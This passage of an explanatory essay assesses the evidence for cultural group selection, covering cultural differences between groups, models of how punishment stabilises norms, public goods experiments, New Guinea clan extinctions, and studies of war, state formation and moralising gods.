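Conformity can also stop a better norm from spreading. Under the three-adult rule, a norm that 10% of a group follow drops to about 3% in the next generation, however much everyone would gain by adopting it. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) describes a similar obstacle that does not depend on conformist learning. In one population, people may not steal livestock from anyone who follows the same norm, while in another the ban covers only relatives. The first norm is better for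 everyone, but a herder in the second population cannot profitably adopt it alone, because he would be breaking the local norm and his neighbours would still steal from him. To benefit, he has to move to the first population, or most of his own people have to switch together.

Punishing people who deviate keeps groups different in much the same way, and so does the difficulty of copying a whole institution. Richerson and colleagues (2016), in *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation*, note that outsiders seldom see all of another society's rules working together, and that nobody can try out an institution until many others have adopted it. Business firms similarly struggle to copy successful rivals, even by hiring their staff, because much of what makes a firm successful lies in unspoken routines.

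These barriers support the argument's first premise but weaken its fourth, that success spreads a group's norms. If outsiders cannot easily copy an institution, it will spread mainly when the groups that have it grow, conquer or absorb others.

### Neighbouring nations

*Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality* (Bell, Richerson and McElreath, 2009) compared cultural and genetic differences between neighbouring nations. The cultural data came from the World Values Survey, a survey of attitudes and beliefs in many countries. Khan used the paper's median values to calculate how many times larger a group's net gain from altruism must be than the altruist's loss. The ratio was about 14 for culture and 312 for genes, corresponding to F_ST values of about 0.066 and 0.003.

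Bell and colleagues thought they had probably underestimated the cultural differences, according to a passage quoted in Cognition and Culture's *The cultural group selection hypothesis*. They were less sure about the genetic differences. Modern nations are far larger than the groups people lived in during the last ice age, and small populations drift apart genetically by chance. The economist Samuel Bowles, who has argued that genetic group selection shaped early humans, used a genetic F_ST of 0.076 for ancient groups. If that were right, those groups would have differed in their genes as much as neighbouring nations now differ in their values. But Bell and colleagues doubted that living populations support a figure that high, and Handley and Mathew report that critics consider it inflated. Handley and Mathew also cite a recent analysis of 27 adjacent ethnic groups in the Kasai region of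 the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in which the largest genetic F_ST was 0.002.

### Herders in northern Kenya

Nations have schools, laws and border controls, which most human societies have lacked. Handley and Mathew therefore studied four peoples who herd cattle, camels, sheep and goats in the dry savanna of northern Kenya: the Turkana (about a million people), the Samburu (250,000), the Borana (160,000) and the Rendille (60,000). Their herds compete for the same pasture and water. Communities sometimes agree to share these, and sometimes raid one another for livestock and drive their rivals off the best land.

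The sample was 793 people from nine clans. The Turkana respondents also came from three territorial sections, which have grazing rights in different areas. To measure culture, interviewers asked 759 of the 793 whether they agreed with 49 statements about how people should behave. The statements covered cooperation, crime and punishment, raiding, family life, and customs that mark membership of a group. Handley and Mathew calculated F_ST for each statement and averaged the results. Between ethnic groups, the average ranged from 0.087 to 0.215, so roughly 10 to 20% of the variation in norms lay between ethnic groups. Between clans of the same ethnic group, and between Turkana sections, it ranged from 0.002 to 0.058.

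To measure cooperation, the interviewers described 16 situations in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for instance by sharing a well or stealing livestock, and asked whether that person had acted rightly. Each respondent heard about only one kind of stranger, who came from the same clan, another clan of the same people, or a neighbouring people. For some Turkana, the stranger came from their own or another section.

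People approved of cooperation less often when the stranger's group was more culturally distant. An increase in cultural F_ST from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the predicted chance that a respondent would endorse the cooperative act. Geographic distance had no significant effect once the analysis included cultural distance. When Handley and Mathew split the norms by subject, differences in raiding norms predicted cooperation best.

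They take this to confirm a central prediction of cultural group selection. If competition is strongest between the groups that differ most, it should produce norms that tell people in those groups to help fellow members and not outsiders. They also argue against a simpler explanation, that people adopt whatever norms they can see will benefit them. Raiding accounts for half of all deaths among adult men in one Turkana area, and elders periodically try to negotiate peace. Yet Turkana norms encourage raids on other peoples while forbidding raids on nearly a million fellow Turkana.

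The evidence for that prediction is weaker than it looks. The interviewers usually did not say which neighbouring people the stranger came from, so nearly everyone who heard about an outsider was assigned the same F_ST value, the average across all six pairs of peoples. The analysis therefore mostly compares how people regard their own ethnic group with how they regard everyone else, and many theories predict that people will favour their own group.

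One question, which asked some Rendille about the Samburu by name, was an exception to this pattern. The Rendille were more willing to endorse cooperation with the Samburu than with another Rendille clan, though they were culturally closer to the other clan. Handley and Mathew explain that the Rendille are few and militarily weak and need the Samburu's friendship, so their elders may have worked out suitable norms by deliberation. That is plausible, but Handley and Mathew reject this kind of self-interested rule-making as an explanation elsewhere. Continued raiding does not rule it out, since elders may see the value of peace but be unable to make young men on both sides keep it.

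The interviews also recorded what people said was right, which may differ from what they do. But the study is much stronger as evidence that neighbouring peoples have different norms, because that finding does not depend on why the norms arose.

### What these differences demand

In the simplest model, cooperation spreads if F_ST × b > c, so the benefit b must be more than 1/F_ST times the cooperator's loss c.

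| Groups compared | Trait | F_ST | Benefit must exceed cost by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasai ethnic groups, most different pair | Genes | 0.002 | 500 |
| Neighbouring nations, median (Bell and colleagues) | Genes | 0.003 | about 310 |
| Neighbouring nations, median (Bell and colleagues) | Values | 0.066 | 15 |
| Kenyan clans and territorial sections (Handley and Mathew) | Norms | 0.002 to 0.058 | 17 to 500 |
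| Kenyan ethnic groups (Handley and Mathew) | Norms | 0.087 to 0.215 | 5 to 11 |

For selection between the Kenyan peoples to favor his sacrifice, a herder who gives up the equivalent of one cow must produce the equivalent of 5 to 11 cows for his group. Defending a well or a large herd might achieve that. Genetic selection between large groups looks hopeless by this measure, because it is hard to think of an ordinary sacrifice that returns 500 times what was given up. But even culture does not make every kind of group a good candidate for selection. Selection between clans looks poor, and World Values Survey answers suggest that only 1 or 2% of the variation lies between ethnic groups within the same country, which would require a return of 50 to 100 times the sacrifice.

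These ratios are also rough because each averages over many questions, while the condition concerns the particular norm that is supposed to spread. A people may differ sharply from its neighbours over marriage but hardly at all over whether men should fight for the group.

The condition also assumes that costs and benefits are additive, which they often are not. A code of laws, for example, works well only if most people follow the same one. *Why cultural distance can promote* shows that in such cases a higher F_ST can either help or hinder a norm that benefits the group.

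Differences between groups can hinder the better norm. Suppose that 60% of the people across two groups of equal size follow it, and that children use the three-adult rule. If each group has 60% followers, F_ST is zero and everyone in both groups ends up following the norm. If one group has 100% and the other 20%, F_ST is 0.67, but the second group loses the norm and the overall share falls to 50%. The norm can then recover only if the first group replaces, absorbs or persuades the second.

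### Inherited norms or local conditions

People in two places may behave differently because they live in different conditions, even if they learned the same norms. Lamba and Mace (2011), in *Demography and ecology drive variation in cooperation across human populations*, pointed out that most earlier comparisons had sampled only one population from each society, so they couldn't separate the effects of culture from those of local conditions. Lamba and Mace instead compared villages of a single people and found that cooperation varied among them too, which they attributed to demography and ecology.

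Research elsewhere supports them. Smith, Dyble and colleagues, in *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter-gatherer cooperation*, found that cooperation varied greatly between camps of the Agta, foragers in the Philippines, and depended on local circumstances, including how often a camp's membership changed. Wu, Ji and colleagues (2015), in *Cooperation is related to dispersal patterns in Sino-Tibetan populations*, ran economic games in 36 villages in south-western China and found that villagers cooperated less with one another where few men or women moved away. This finding can support either side, because custom largely determines who leaves home at marriage.

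Henrich, Richerson and colleagues (2012), whose work Lamba and Mace had criticized, replied that the new study extended theirs because it too had found differences between communities that individual characteristics could not explain. They are right that variation between villages does not rule out norms, because villages can have their own norms, and a shared norm can lead to different conduct in different conditions. But if people with the same norm can behave differently, then differences in behaviour between societies are also weak evidence that their norms differ.

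A better test compares people with different traditions who live in the same place. Richerson and colleagues describe one from a Tanzanian village where two ethnic groups, the Sukuma and the Pimbwe, live. Villagers played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The Sukuma made some of the highest average offers recorded in this game, while the Pimbwe made quite low ones. The village's surroundings cannot explain that gap, which is hard to reconcile with the view that local ecology accounts for all differences between groups. But the two groups could still differ in wealth or livelihood, as the Sukuma are farmers and herders who have been expanding into new land, and the evidence comes from only one village.

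### Differences without borders

Ross and Atkinson (2016), in *Cultural differentiation does not entail group-level structure*, a commentary on Richerson and colleagues, object that a high F_ST does not show that separate groups exist. Customs may change gradually with distance, as dialects often do. If 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of people follow some norm in five successive villages along a road, F_ST is 0.64 between the two end villages but only about 0.04 to 0.06 between neighbours. A researcher who sampled only the end villages would conclude that they held two sharply different peoples, though there is no border along the road.

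This matters because groups mostly compete with their neighbours. In the example, selection between adjacent villages would need a benefit at least 16 times the cost, but judging by the figure for the end villages, less than twice the cost would seem enough.

Handley and Mathew's Kenyan results are open to this objection because cultural and geographic distance were correlated at 0.93. But the four peoples' territories shift and overlap, and every pair of peoples differed more than any pair of clans or sections did. Both facts suggest that the boundaries are real. To settle the matter, researchers would need to compare people who live close together on opposite sides of an ethnic boundary with people who live equally far apart on the same side.

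### Whether the differences last

F_ST measures how much groups differ at one moment, not how long the differences last. Some customs last much longer than others. In a comparison of 277 African societies, family and kinship customs strongly followed the ancestry of the societies' languages, which suggests that people had passed down many of these customs for a very long time.

Other values change within a lifetime. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed World Values Survey answers from more than 400,000 people in 76 countries. Open Forum's *Growing apart* reports that they tracked 40 values between 1981 and 2022, many of them about openness or obedience. High-income Western countries became more distinct from the rest of the world, but countries within the same region became more alike. Scimex's *Are the world's cultures growing apart?* illustrates the divergence between countries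 with Pakistan and Australia, which disapproved of divorce and disobedient children to a similar degree a few decades ago.

The trend within regions matters more for cultural group selection than the global trend, at least where countries compete mainly with their neighbours. The regional trend suggests that selection has had less and less difference between neighbours to act on, even as the world has become more varied. Values that shift noticeably in forty years may also change too fast for selection between societies to act on them. The premise that culture keeps groups different enough therefore looks strongest for customs such as kinship rules, which people learn early and seldom revise, and weakest for the attitudes that most surveys measure.

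## How enforcement stabilises norms, good and bad

The argument's second premise is that enforcement stops free riders from displacing people who follow a cooperative norm. Punishment can make following a rule more advantageous than breaking it, but someone has to bear the burden of punishing, and punishment can stabilise a bad rule as firmly as a good one.

### Who pays for punishment

In the four-player public goods game described earlier, a player whose three partners contribute everything ends with 32 units if he contributes everything too, and with 44 if he contributes nothing. Suppose each partner can then spend 3 units to take 9 away from him.

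| Partners who punish | Free rider ends with | Each punisher ends with | Each partner who does not punish ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | – | 24 |
| One | 35 | 21 | 24 |
| Two | 26 | 21 | 24 |
| Three | 17 | 21 | – |

If two or three partners punish, the free rider ends with less than 32 units and would have done better to contribute. But a partner who leaves the punishing to others always ends 3 units ahead of those who do it. Obeying the rule while leaving others to enforce it is called second-order free riding. Each partner has the same reason not to punish, and once two of them don't, the free rider again does better by withholding. *When Punishment Pays* (2013) notes that punishment therefore seems to replace one puzzle about cooperation with another.

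In *Why People Punish Defectors*, Henrich and Boyd (2001) reject three earlier explanations of why people punish defectors. The first is that a state does the punishing, but people punished one another before states existed, and states still play little part in many small societies that cooperate a great deal. The second assumes that punishing costs nothing, but even a tiny cost would leave the behaviour unexplained. The third is that people punish those who fail to punish, and those who fail to punish *them*, and so on without end. Henrich and Boyd accept the logic of this but think it looks like a mathematical trick, since nobody seems to behave that way.

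Their own answer starts from the fact that contributing costs a player 12 units every round, because he gives 20 and gets 8 back, while punishing costs nothing when everybody obeys. If all four players mean to contribute and punish, but each forgets to contribute once in a hundred rounds, a punisher meets an average of 0.03 offenders a round and spends 0.09 units punishing them. A second-order free rider saves only that much, so even a weak force could keep people punishing.

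### A slight pull towards the majority

In Henrich and Boyd's model, the weak force is conformity. People mostly copy whoever earns most, but they also have a slight tendency to copy the majority. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to conformity. Each round begins with a chance to contribute, followed by a limited number of punishment stages. In the first stage, members can fine those who did not contribute. In the second, they can fine those who failed to punish in the first, and so on.

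Without any punishment, α would have to exceed one half to keep people contributing. Henrich and Boyd think this very unlikely, because in a society that conformist no new practice could ever spread. With a single stage of punishment, α need only exceed roughly

e × φ/ρ

where e is the chance that a person who means to obey slips up, φ is the cost of punishing someone and ρ is the fine. If people slip up once in a hundred times and the fine is three times the cost of imposing it, the threshold is about 0.003. Each further stage multiplies it by Ne, where N is the size of the group. In a group of 20 the second stage needs an α of only about 0.0007, because a second-stage punisher has work to do only when one person has failed to contribute and another has then failed to punish him.

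Once conformity keeps people punishing at the last stage, self-interest is enough to sustain the earlier ones. Members fine anyone who failed to punish at the previous stage, so punishing there is in each member's interest, and the same incentive applies at each earlier stage, back to contributing. Conformity can also make up for fines that are too small. If a free rider can expect fines worth 80% of what he saves, an α of about 0.17 is enough. Henrich and Boyd suggest this may be why Americans pay more tax than fear of the penalties would justify, and why people wait in line or vote.

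The model gives less support for enforcement in large groups than it first appears to. Extra stages help only if Ne is below 1. In a group of 200 where one person in a hundred slips up, there are about two offenders every round, so punishers usually have someone to punish. The threshold for a single stage does not depend on group size, partly because the model assumes that people deciding whom to imitate weigh a difference in earnings against the largest difference possible. Here that is a fine from every member, so it grows with the group. In a group of a thousand, a punisher would have about ten offenders to deal with each round at the same rate, and real people might well notice that those who did not punish were richer.

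The model requires only weak conformity, so the mixed laboratory evidence on conformity is less damaging than it might seem. But if people in these situations copy only the successful, nothing supports the last stage, and the earlier stages collapse with it.

### Competition where few people offend

*The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) uses competition between groups instead of conformity. Altruistic punishment is punishment that leaves the punisher worse off but benefits others. The simulated groups contain free riders, people who contribute but never punish, and people who do both. Groups meet in pairs, and the one with more contributors is more likely to win and replace the other with a copy of itself. If 90% of one group and 40% of the other contribute, the first wins three times in four.

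Without punishment, competition between groups has to offset the whole disadvantage of contributing. When punishers are common and offenders rare, it has to offset only the small burden of dealing with the occasional offender. Boyd and colleagues accordingly found more cooperation in simulations with punishers than in simulations without them. Cooperation rose with the size of the fine and the frequency of conflict. It fell as punishing became more burdensome, and it was harder to sustain when punishers bore a fixed burden whether or not anyone offended. Human enforcement often involves fixed burdens, such as the wages a village pays a night watchman even in years when nobody offends.

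In a later solo paper, *Exploring the Evolution of Altruistic Punishment with a PDE Model*, Cooney (2024) replaces these simulations with equations for a very large number of very large groups. Suppose contributing costs 1 and creates a benefit of 2, being ready to punish costs a fixed 0.2, and a free rider surrounded entirely by punishers loses 2.5. In a group of only punishers and free riders, the punishers do better if they make up more than 48% of the group, and their share then rises to 100%, while below 48% it falls to zero. Both outcomes are stable.

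This result doesn't hold if some people contribute but never punish. They avoid the fixed 0.2 that punishers lose even when there is nobody to punish, so they displace the punishers, and free riders then displace them. If punishers instead lose something only when they meet an offender, the two kinds of contributor earn the same as long as everyone obeys. Nothing then keeps the punishers' numbers up, so their share could drift by chance below 40%, the point at which free riding starts to earn more than contributing, without anybody in the group noticing a change.

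The equations also show that starting enforcement can make a group worse off at first. In a group split evenly between punishers and free riders, the average payoff is about −0.2, compared with 0 in a group of free riders and 0.8 in a group of punishers. The mixed group does worst because it imposes many fines, which destroy wealth. With these numbers, punishers must make up more than two-thirds of a group before its average payoff exceeds that of a group with no cooperation.

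Whether this matters depends on what decides contests between groups. In Boyd and colleagues' model, the number of contributors decides, which may suit a battle, so the half-and-half group beats a group of free riders. The half-and-half group would lose if wealth decided instead. In Cooney's model, where victory depends on average payoffs, heavier fines could make the population poorer in the long run, until the fines were heavy enough to make it richer again.

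### "Or anything else"

This reasoning applies to bad rules as well as good ones. Boyd and Richerson made the point in the title of a 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. The paper examines what it calls moralistic strategies, whose followers obey a rule, punish those who break it, and punish those who fail to punish. If the punishments are severe enough, such a strategy is stable once it is common, even if the behaviour it demands burdens each person and benefits nobody.

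The four-player game illustrates this if the rule that everyone must contribute is replaced with a rule that everyone must burn 10 of his 20 units. A player who obeys keeps 10, while one who refuses loses a total of 27 in fines from the other three and ends 7 units in debt. Each player therefore burns his 10 units and, as long as the others would also fine him for not punishing, fines anyone who refuses. Members of a contributing group end with 32 units each, members of a group without rules with 20, and members of a burning group with 10. In all three groups, no one can do better by changing only his own behaviour.

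Smith quotes Boyd and Richerson's later statement of the result: "It is irrelevant whether X benefits the group or is socially destructive." A norm's stability is therefore no evidence that it is useful. People who defend an old custom by saying it must have survived for a reason may be right, but the reason may be only that everyone expects a penalty for dropping it.

It is harder to say how many real norms are like the rule about burning money. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* (2022) gives food taboos, clothing customs and female genital cutting as examples of what enforcement can sustain. Smith is more doubtful, citing research suggesting that some apparently harmful practices, including genital cutting and accusations of witchcraft, may bring reproductive advantages to those who take part. But biologists measure such an advantage in surviving children, so a custom can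 provide one and still injure the people who undergo it.

Smith also cites a survey of 60 cultures in which people everywhere approved of much the same things, such as helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and being brave. He argues that morals should vary more than this if punishment can support any norm. The survey is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because it looked for judgements about forms of cooperation that evolutionary theory had already picked out, and did not count harmful rules. A people can admire bravery and still enforce a ruinous dowry custom. Smith himself allows that groups with the worst norms may already have disappeared, and the theory would lead one to expect this.

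### Choosing among stable norms

If many norms are stable, stability alone cannot explain why useful ones are common. In the theory, useful norms become common through equilibrium selection among groups. Henrich and Boyd state that their model of punishment does not by itself explain human cooperation, because a group in which nobody contributes or punishes is also stable.

Competition between groups needs to do much less when the groups are already stable than when it must sustain altruism. In the two groups of a hundred, free riders gained ground in every generation, and competition between groups had to outpace them continually. A stable norm recovers without that competition. In Cooney's model, if free riders move into the group that needs 48% punishers and the punishers fall from 100% to 80%, their share climbs back. Punishers who move into a group of free riders and reach only 20% disappear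 again. The two groups therefore stay different even if they do not compete for generations, and when one displaces the other, its norm has not decayed in the meantime. In terms of the Price equation, selection within the cooperative group now favours the people who follow its rule.

Competition should also favour groups that lose less through enforcing their rules. In Henrich and Boyd's model, the average member of a cooperative group gains the benefit of cooperation, minus what members give up to cooperate and what they lose by punishing and being punished. If two groups cooperate equally well, the one with fewer offenders or milder penalties keeps more of the benefit. It can support more children or a larger army, and its neighbours are more likely to imitate its members.

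The same stability makes it hard for the first cooperative group to appear. If a group needs nearly half its members to be punishers before punishing becomes advantageous, a few reformers cannot start the process. Smith points out that these models mostly assume that chance carries some groups over the threshold, which is believable for a band of 20 people but much less so for a town. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* (2022) discusses another route, in which people can decline to take part. When free riders are common, the joint project is worth little, so many people drop out, and those who remain may be few enough for contributors and punishers to get started.

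Competition can also select only among the norms that exist. If one group's norm is to burn half its wealth and its only rival's is to burn a quarter, the rival's norm wins even though it is also harmful.

### Moving to the group that punishes

In the laboratory, people sometimes choose enforcement for themselves. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006), 84 participants played a public goods game for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, every player chose between two groups. Players in one group could only contribute, while those in the other could afterwards spend money to punish or reward one another. Each unit spent on punishment took three units from its target. Everyone could see what the members of both groups had contributed and earned.

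Only about a third of players chose the group with sanctions in the opening round. By the end, more than 90% were in it, contributing nearly everything they had, while contributions in the group without sanctions had fallen almost to zero. Many players who had free ridden without sanctions began to contribute as soon as they moved, and a good number also started punishing.

This is a small example of the third and fourth premises, since the group with the better norm did better and grew by attracting people who then adopted the norm. But conditions were very favourable. Moving was free and instant, neither group could turn anyone away, and every player saw accurate figures on how the other group was doing. A peasant wondering whether the next valley has better laws has none of these advantages. The experimenters had also provided a cheap means of punishment, so the players only had to decide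 whether to use it, which is a much smaller step than inventing it.

### When contributors pay the fines

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter found that the same form of punishment can have very different effects. They ran the same experiment in 16 cities, from Boston and Zurich to Minsk, Riyadh and Chengdu, with 1,120 participants, nearly all students. Groups of four played ten rounds with the same payoffs as in the game above. After each round, players could spend tokens to punish one another, and each token spent took three from the target.

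Players in every city punished people who had contributed less than they had, and did so with similar severity. The cities differed far more in how often players punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more. This was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham, but in Muscat and Athens it was about as common as punishing free riders. Where players punished contributors heavily, allowing punishment did little to increase cooperation. Average contributions ranged from 18 tokens out of 20 in Boston to fewer than 6 in Athens.

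Some of the punishment of high contributors was probably revenge by free riders who had been fined in earlier rounds and suspected them of imposing the fines. Rivalry is another possible motive. *Punishment as a Means of Competition* (2015) reports that free riders in some studies punished when they could cut other players' profits at little cost to themselves. Herrmann and colleagues found more punishment of contributors in places where surveys showed weaker disapproval of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker.

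The experiment shows that the ability to punish is not enough to produce cooperation. Models that begin with punishers who always aim at free riders therefore assume much of what they need to explain. The experiment does not show a stable harmful norm of the kind Boyd and Richerson described, because ten rounds are too few to show stability and a free rider who takes revenge need not think that contributing is wrong. It does supply the variation between groups that the theory's first premise requires, since a group like Boston's and a group like Athens's would use the same power to punish in very different ways.

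### Punishers who gain from punishing

In all the models so far, punishing leaves the punisher worse off, if only slightly. If punishers usually benefit from punishing, second-order free riding is much less of a problem, and theorists do not need conformity or competition between groups to solve it.

A player in the four-player game can sometimes profit from punishing alone. If he spends 5 units, the free rider loses 15, which is more than the 12 gained by withholding. If the free rider then contributes his 20 units in the next round to avoid another fine, the punisher gets back 8. His partners also get 8 without spending anything, so they stay ahead of him, but he is better off than if he had done nothing. In the terms introduced earlier, his punishing is weak altruism, which can spread even when groups form at random. Boyd and Richerson also recognised this possibility in their 1992 paper.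 But the profit shrinks quickly as groups grow. In a group of 40 with the same multiplier, one reformed free rider would earn the punisher only 0.8 units a round.

Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) argue in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* that earlier models made the problem look worse than it is. Those models usually required a punisher to punish every free rider, assumed that fines hurt people without changing their later conduct, and kept people in a single group for life. In their own simulations, people were free to punish only some of the time, free riders could start contributing after a fine, and everyone belonged to several overlapping groups. Punishment and cooperation then evolved because they benefited individuals, even in fairly large groups. These assumptions are all more realistic, and the result shows that group selection need not be involved. Group selection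 may still have played a part in human history, since a simulation shows only what could have happened.

Experiments give this view some support. Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues (2012), in *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, looked for cases in which people punishing to uphold a group's norms would act differently from people punishing to get better treatment. In every such case, their subjects acted like people punishing to get better treatment. But the review *Punishment* (2019) notes that people in laboratory games also punish when nobody is watching and they will never meet the offender again, so they gain nothing by it. This may be another case of a psychology that misfires with strangers, but that kind of explanation is hard to test.

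Akdeniz and van Veelen offer a different reason why apparently pointless punishment could benefit the punisher. If people know that someone will take revenge even when it harms him, they will avoid provoking him, so he may seldom have to do it. Anger would then be a useful form of commitment because an angry person does not calculate. This mechanism does not require repeated encounters or a particular group structure, but others must be able to tell who is committed. It also does not guarantee good rules. Someone known to reject any unequal split of a sum of money can secure a larger share without increasing the sum, and Akdeniz and van Veelen note that commitments that damage the common good can evolve as well.

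Outside the laboratory, people often arrange for enforcers to lose little, or even gain, by enforcing a rule. Guala (2010), in *Reciprocity*, accepts that costly punishment raises cooperation in experiments but finds little evidence in ethnography, or in the history of shared pastures and fisheries, that voluntary punishment of this kind sustains cooperation. Smith gives examples of what communities do instead. In many systems for managing shared resources, the people who catch offenders keep the fines. In others, members exclude anyone with a bad reputation from future projects, which saves them the trouble of dealing with that person. Such arrangements solve the second-order problem, but someone has to design them.

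### Rules and the people who can enforce them

Manvir Singh, Richard Wrangham and Luke Glowacki (2017) argue in *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules* that people try to impose the rules that suit them, and that a society's rules largely reflect how well the competing parties can enforce their preferences. They call this self-interested enforcement. If most members want the same thing and have similar power, the resulting rules will often benefit the whole group, as with the fishing rights at Alanya.

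When power is unequal, the strong can make rules that benefit themselves. A landlord with armed retainers can enforce rents that impoverish his tenants for generations. Those rents are stable in the same sense as any other norm, because each tenant who refuses to pay does worse than those who pay. In the simpler models, every member can punish every other, and a harmful norm is an accident that nobody wants. Those models leave out norms like these rents, which harm most of the group but persist because the landlord gains from enforcing them.

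Singh and colleagues argue that self-interested enforcement can speed up cultural group selection or hold it back, depending on social conditions. If villagers devise good rules for themselves, competition between groups starts with better rules and has fewer bad ones to remove. If a ruling class blocks reforms that would strengthen the whole country, only an outside threat may change its mind, and even then it may prefer to risk defeat. Competition between groups can remove rules that make a group poorer or cause it to lose wars, but it puts much less pressure on rules that only move wealth from most members to a few, as long as the group stays strong enough to survive.

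## Whether groups have risen and fallen by their norms

Models show that groups with better norms could displace others, but showing that this has happened is harder. A researcher would need to know which norms rival groups followed before they competed, which groups then did better, and what became of the norms. Historians of war usually know who won, but not how each side treated its cheats and cowards. People who study communes or nations often know the rules but can seldom trace their spread from one group to another.

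### Clans that died out in New Guinea

In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson tried to measure how quickly groups replace one another. They searched ethnographies of New Guinea, where small groups fought one another until recently, for records of groups that had disappeared. Later accounts of their results differ. Turchin, in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, reports that 18% of Mae Enga clans died out in each 25-year generation, and that extinction rates among New Guinean peoples ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* gives a single figure of 10%.

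Soltis and colleagues estimated that a single trait that benefits groups would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. A simple calculation gives similar figures. Suppose a norm protects clans completely, so that only clans without it die out, and clans with and without the norm fill the empty places in proportion to how many of each survive. The table shows how long the norm would take to spread from 10% to 90% of clans.

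| Clans without the norm that die out every 25 years | Time for the norm to spread |
|---|---|
| 1.6% | about 6,800 years |
| 10% | about 1,040 years |
| 16.7% | about 600 years |
| 31.3% | about 290 years |

Real norms would spread more slowly, because clans also die out for reasons unrelated to their rules. If the norm only lowered a clan's risk of dying out from 16.7% to 15% per generation, it would take about 5,400 years to spread.

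These figures put an upper bound on how fast selection by extinction can work, but they are not evidence that better norms win. In *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002) acknowledge that the New Guinea records show little about which customs selection might have favoured. A clan may have lost because its neighbours had more men, better ground or luckier alliances.

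The records show that most members of a defeated clan survived, fled to other clans, often ones where they had relatives, and became part of them. Richerson and colleagues note that this rules out genetic group selection but not cultural group selection, provided the refugees adopt their hosts' customs.

Turchin concludes that cultural group selection was weak in New Guinea even though war was intense. By one estimate, 35% of Mae Enga men died of war-related causes, yet New Guinea has more than a thousand languages, which means whole peoples have rarely replaced one another there. Most of the fighting was between clans of the same people. Such clans probably shared most of their norms, as Handley and Mathew found among clans in Kenya, so selection had few differences to act on when they fought.

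Turchin suggests that New Guinea never developed large states, despite its long history of farming, because mountains and thick forest kept wars small. On the Eurasian steppe, by contrast, speakers of Iranian languages, then of Turkic and Mongolic ones, and later Russians spread across thousands of kilometres. Readers of his post suggested other reasons for the lack of large states in New Guinea, including a population of under a million and root crops that tax collectors could not monitor as easily as grain.

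The Nuer and the Dinka, cattle-keeping peoples of what is now South Sudan, are a better case for the theory because the records include a relevant custom. The custom is bridewealth, a payment, here in cattle, from the groom's family to the bride's. According to the anthropologist Raymond Kelly, whose account Richerson and colleagues summarise, the Nuer's bridewealth rules led them to maintain larger tribes than the Dinka, so they could bring more men to a fight. The Nuer expanded rapidly at the Dinka's expense in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and many Dinka lineages survived and joined Nuer tribes.

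If Kelly is right, a difference in norms decided the long contest between the Nuer and the Dinka, and the Nuer way of life spread. But the norm concerned marriage payments, and it helped the Nuer by making their tribes larger. Their warriors did not have to be braver or more loyal than the Dinka. The case is therefore better evidence that norms can decide which group wins than that cooperative norms do.

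### War and the growth of states

Turchin, Thomas Currie and colleagues tested the theory on a much larger scale in *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies* (2013). They divided Africa and Eurasia into squares 100 kilometres across and simulated the period from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. Each farming square began as an independent community that could acquire "ultrasocial" traits, meaning institutions that hold large states together but are a burden to maintain. States with more of these traits were more likely to win wars and less likely to break up, and losers sometimes took on the victors' traits. Horse-based military technology spread from the steppe and made wars more intense.

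The simulation accounted for 65% of the variation in where and when large states actually appeared. A version without the spread of military technology accounted for only 16%.

Smith explains that Turchin's version of the theory needs neither conformity nor punishment to keep groups stable. Costly institutions last because states without them lose, and if the competition stopped they would probably become simpler. The 2013 study did not test this directly, because nobody measured the ultrasocial traits in real societies. It compared only the size of states with the historical record. A state can also grow because it has more horses, or because a small elite has learned to tax people it has conquered.

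Later tests also found that war mattered. Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020) analysed the largest societies in Africa and Eurasia over 3,000 years. Large societies were more common where people had farmed for longer and in places closer to the steppe. The researchers used closeness to the steppe as a sign of more intense warfare. The land's natural potential for farming made no difference. But distance from the steppe is a rough measure of war, because places near the steppe also had more contact with the trade routes that crossed it.

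In *Disentangling the Evolutionary Drivers of Social Complexity* (2022), Turchin and colleagues used Seshat, a databank that records what historians and archaeologists know about past societies. They compared 17 possible causes of growing social complexity in more than 100,000 combinations. The combination that best explained the growth was rising agricultural productivity together with new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry.

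This is good evidence that war helped to produce large states, but much weaker evidence about norms, because cavalry can give an army an advantage whether or not its members honour their commitments to one another. Supporters can reasonably reply that a state needs discipline and organisation to field thousands of horsemen. But they are then inferring the norms from the cavalry, so they cannot also use the cavalry as independent evidence that the norms caused the victories.

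### The dispute over moralising gods

Seshat's researchers have tried to study one kind of norm more directly. According to the "Big Gods" hypothesis, belief in gods who punish wrongdoing helped strangers trust one another, which let societies grow. If that is right, moralising gods should appear before societies become large.

Harvey Whitehouse, Pieter François and colleagues reported the opposite in *Nature* in 2019. Using data on 414 societies in 30 regions over the past 10,000 years, they found that moralising gods usually appeared after the sharpest rises in social complexity. This suggested that large societies had grown without them.

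Bret Beheim, Quentin Atkinson and colleagues then found that the result depended on how the analysis handled missing data. For about 61% of the entries, nobody knew whether people had believed in a moralising god, and the analysis counted these entries as evidence that they had not. Societies without writing leave no texts about their gods, and writing usually appears once a society is already complex. Counting missing evidence as absence of belief therefore makes moralising gods seem to arrive late almost everywhere. When Beheim and colleagues handled the missing data differently, the order of events reversed. Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the paper in 2021.

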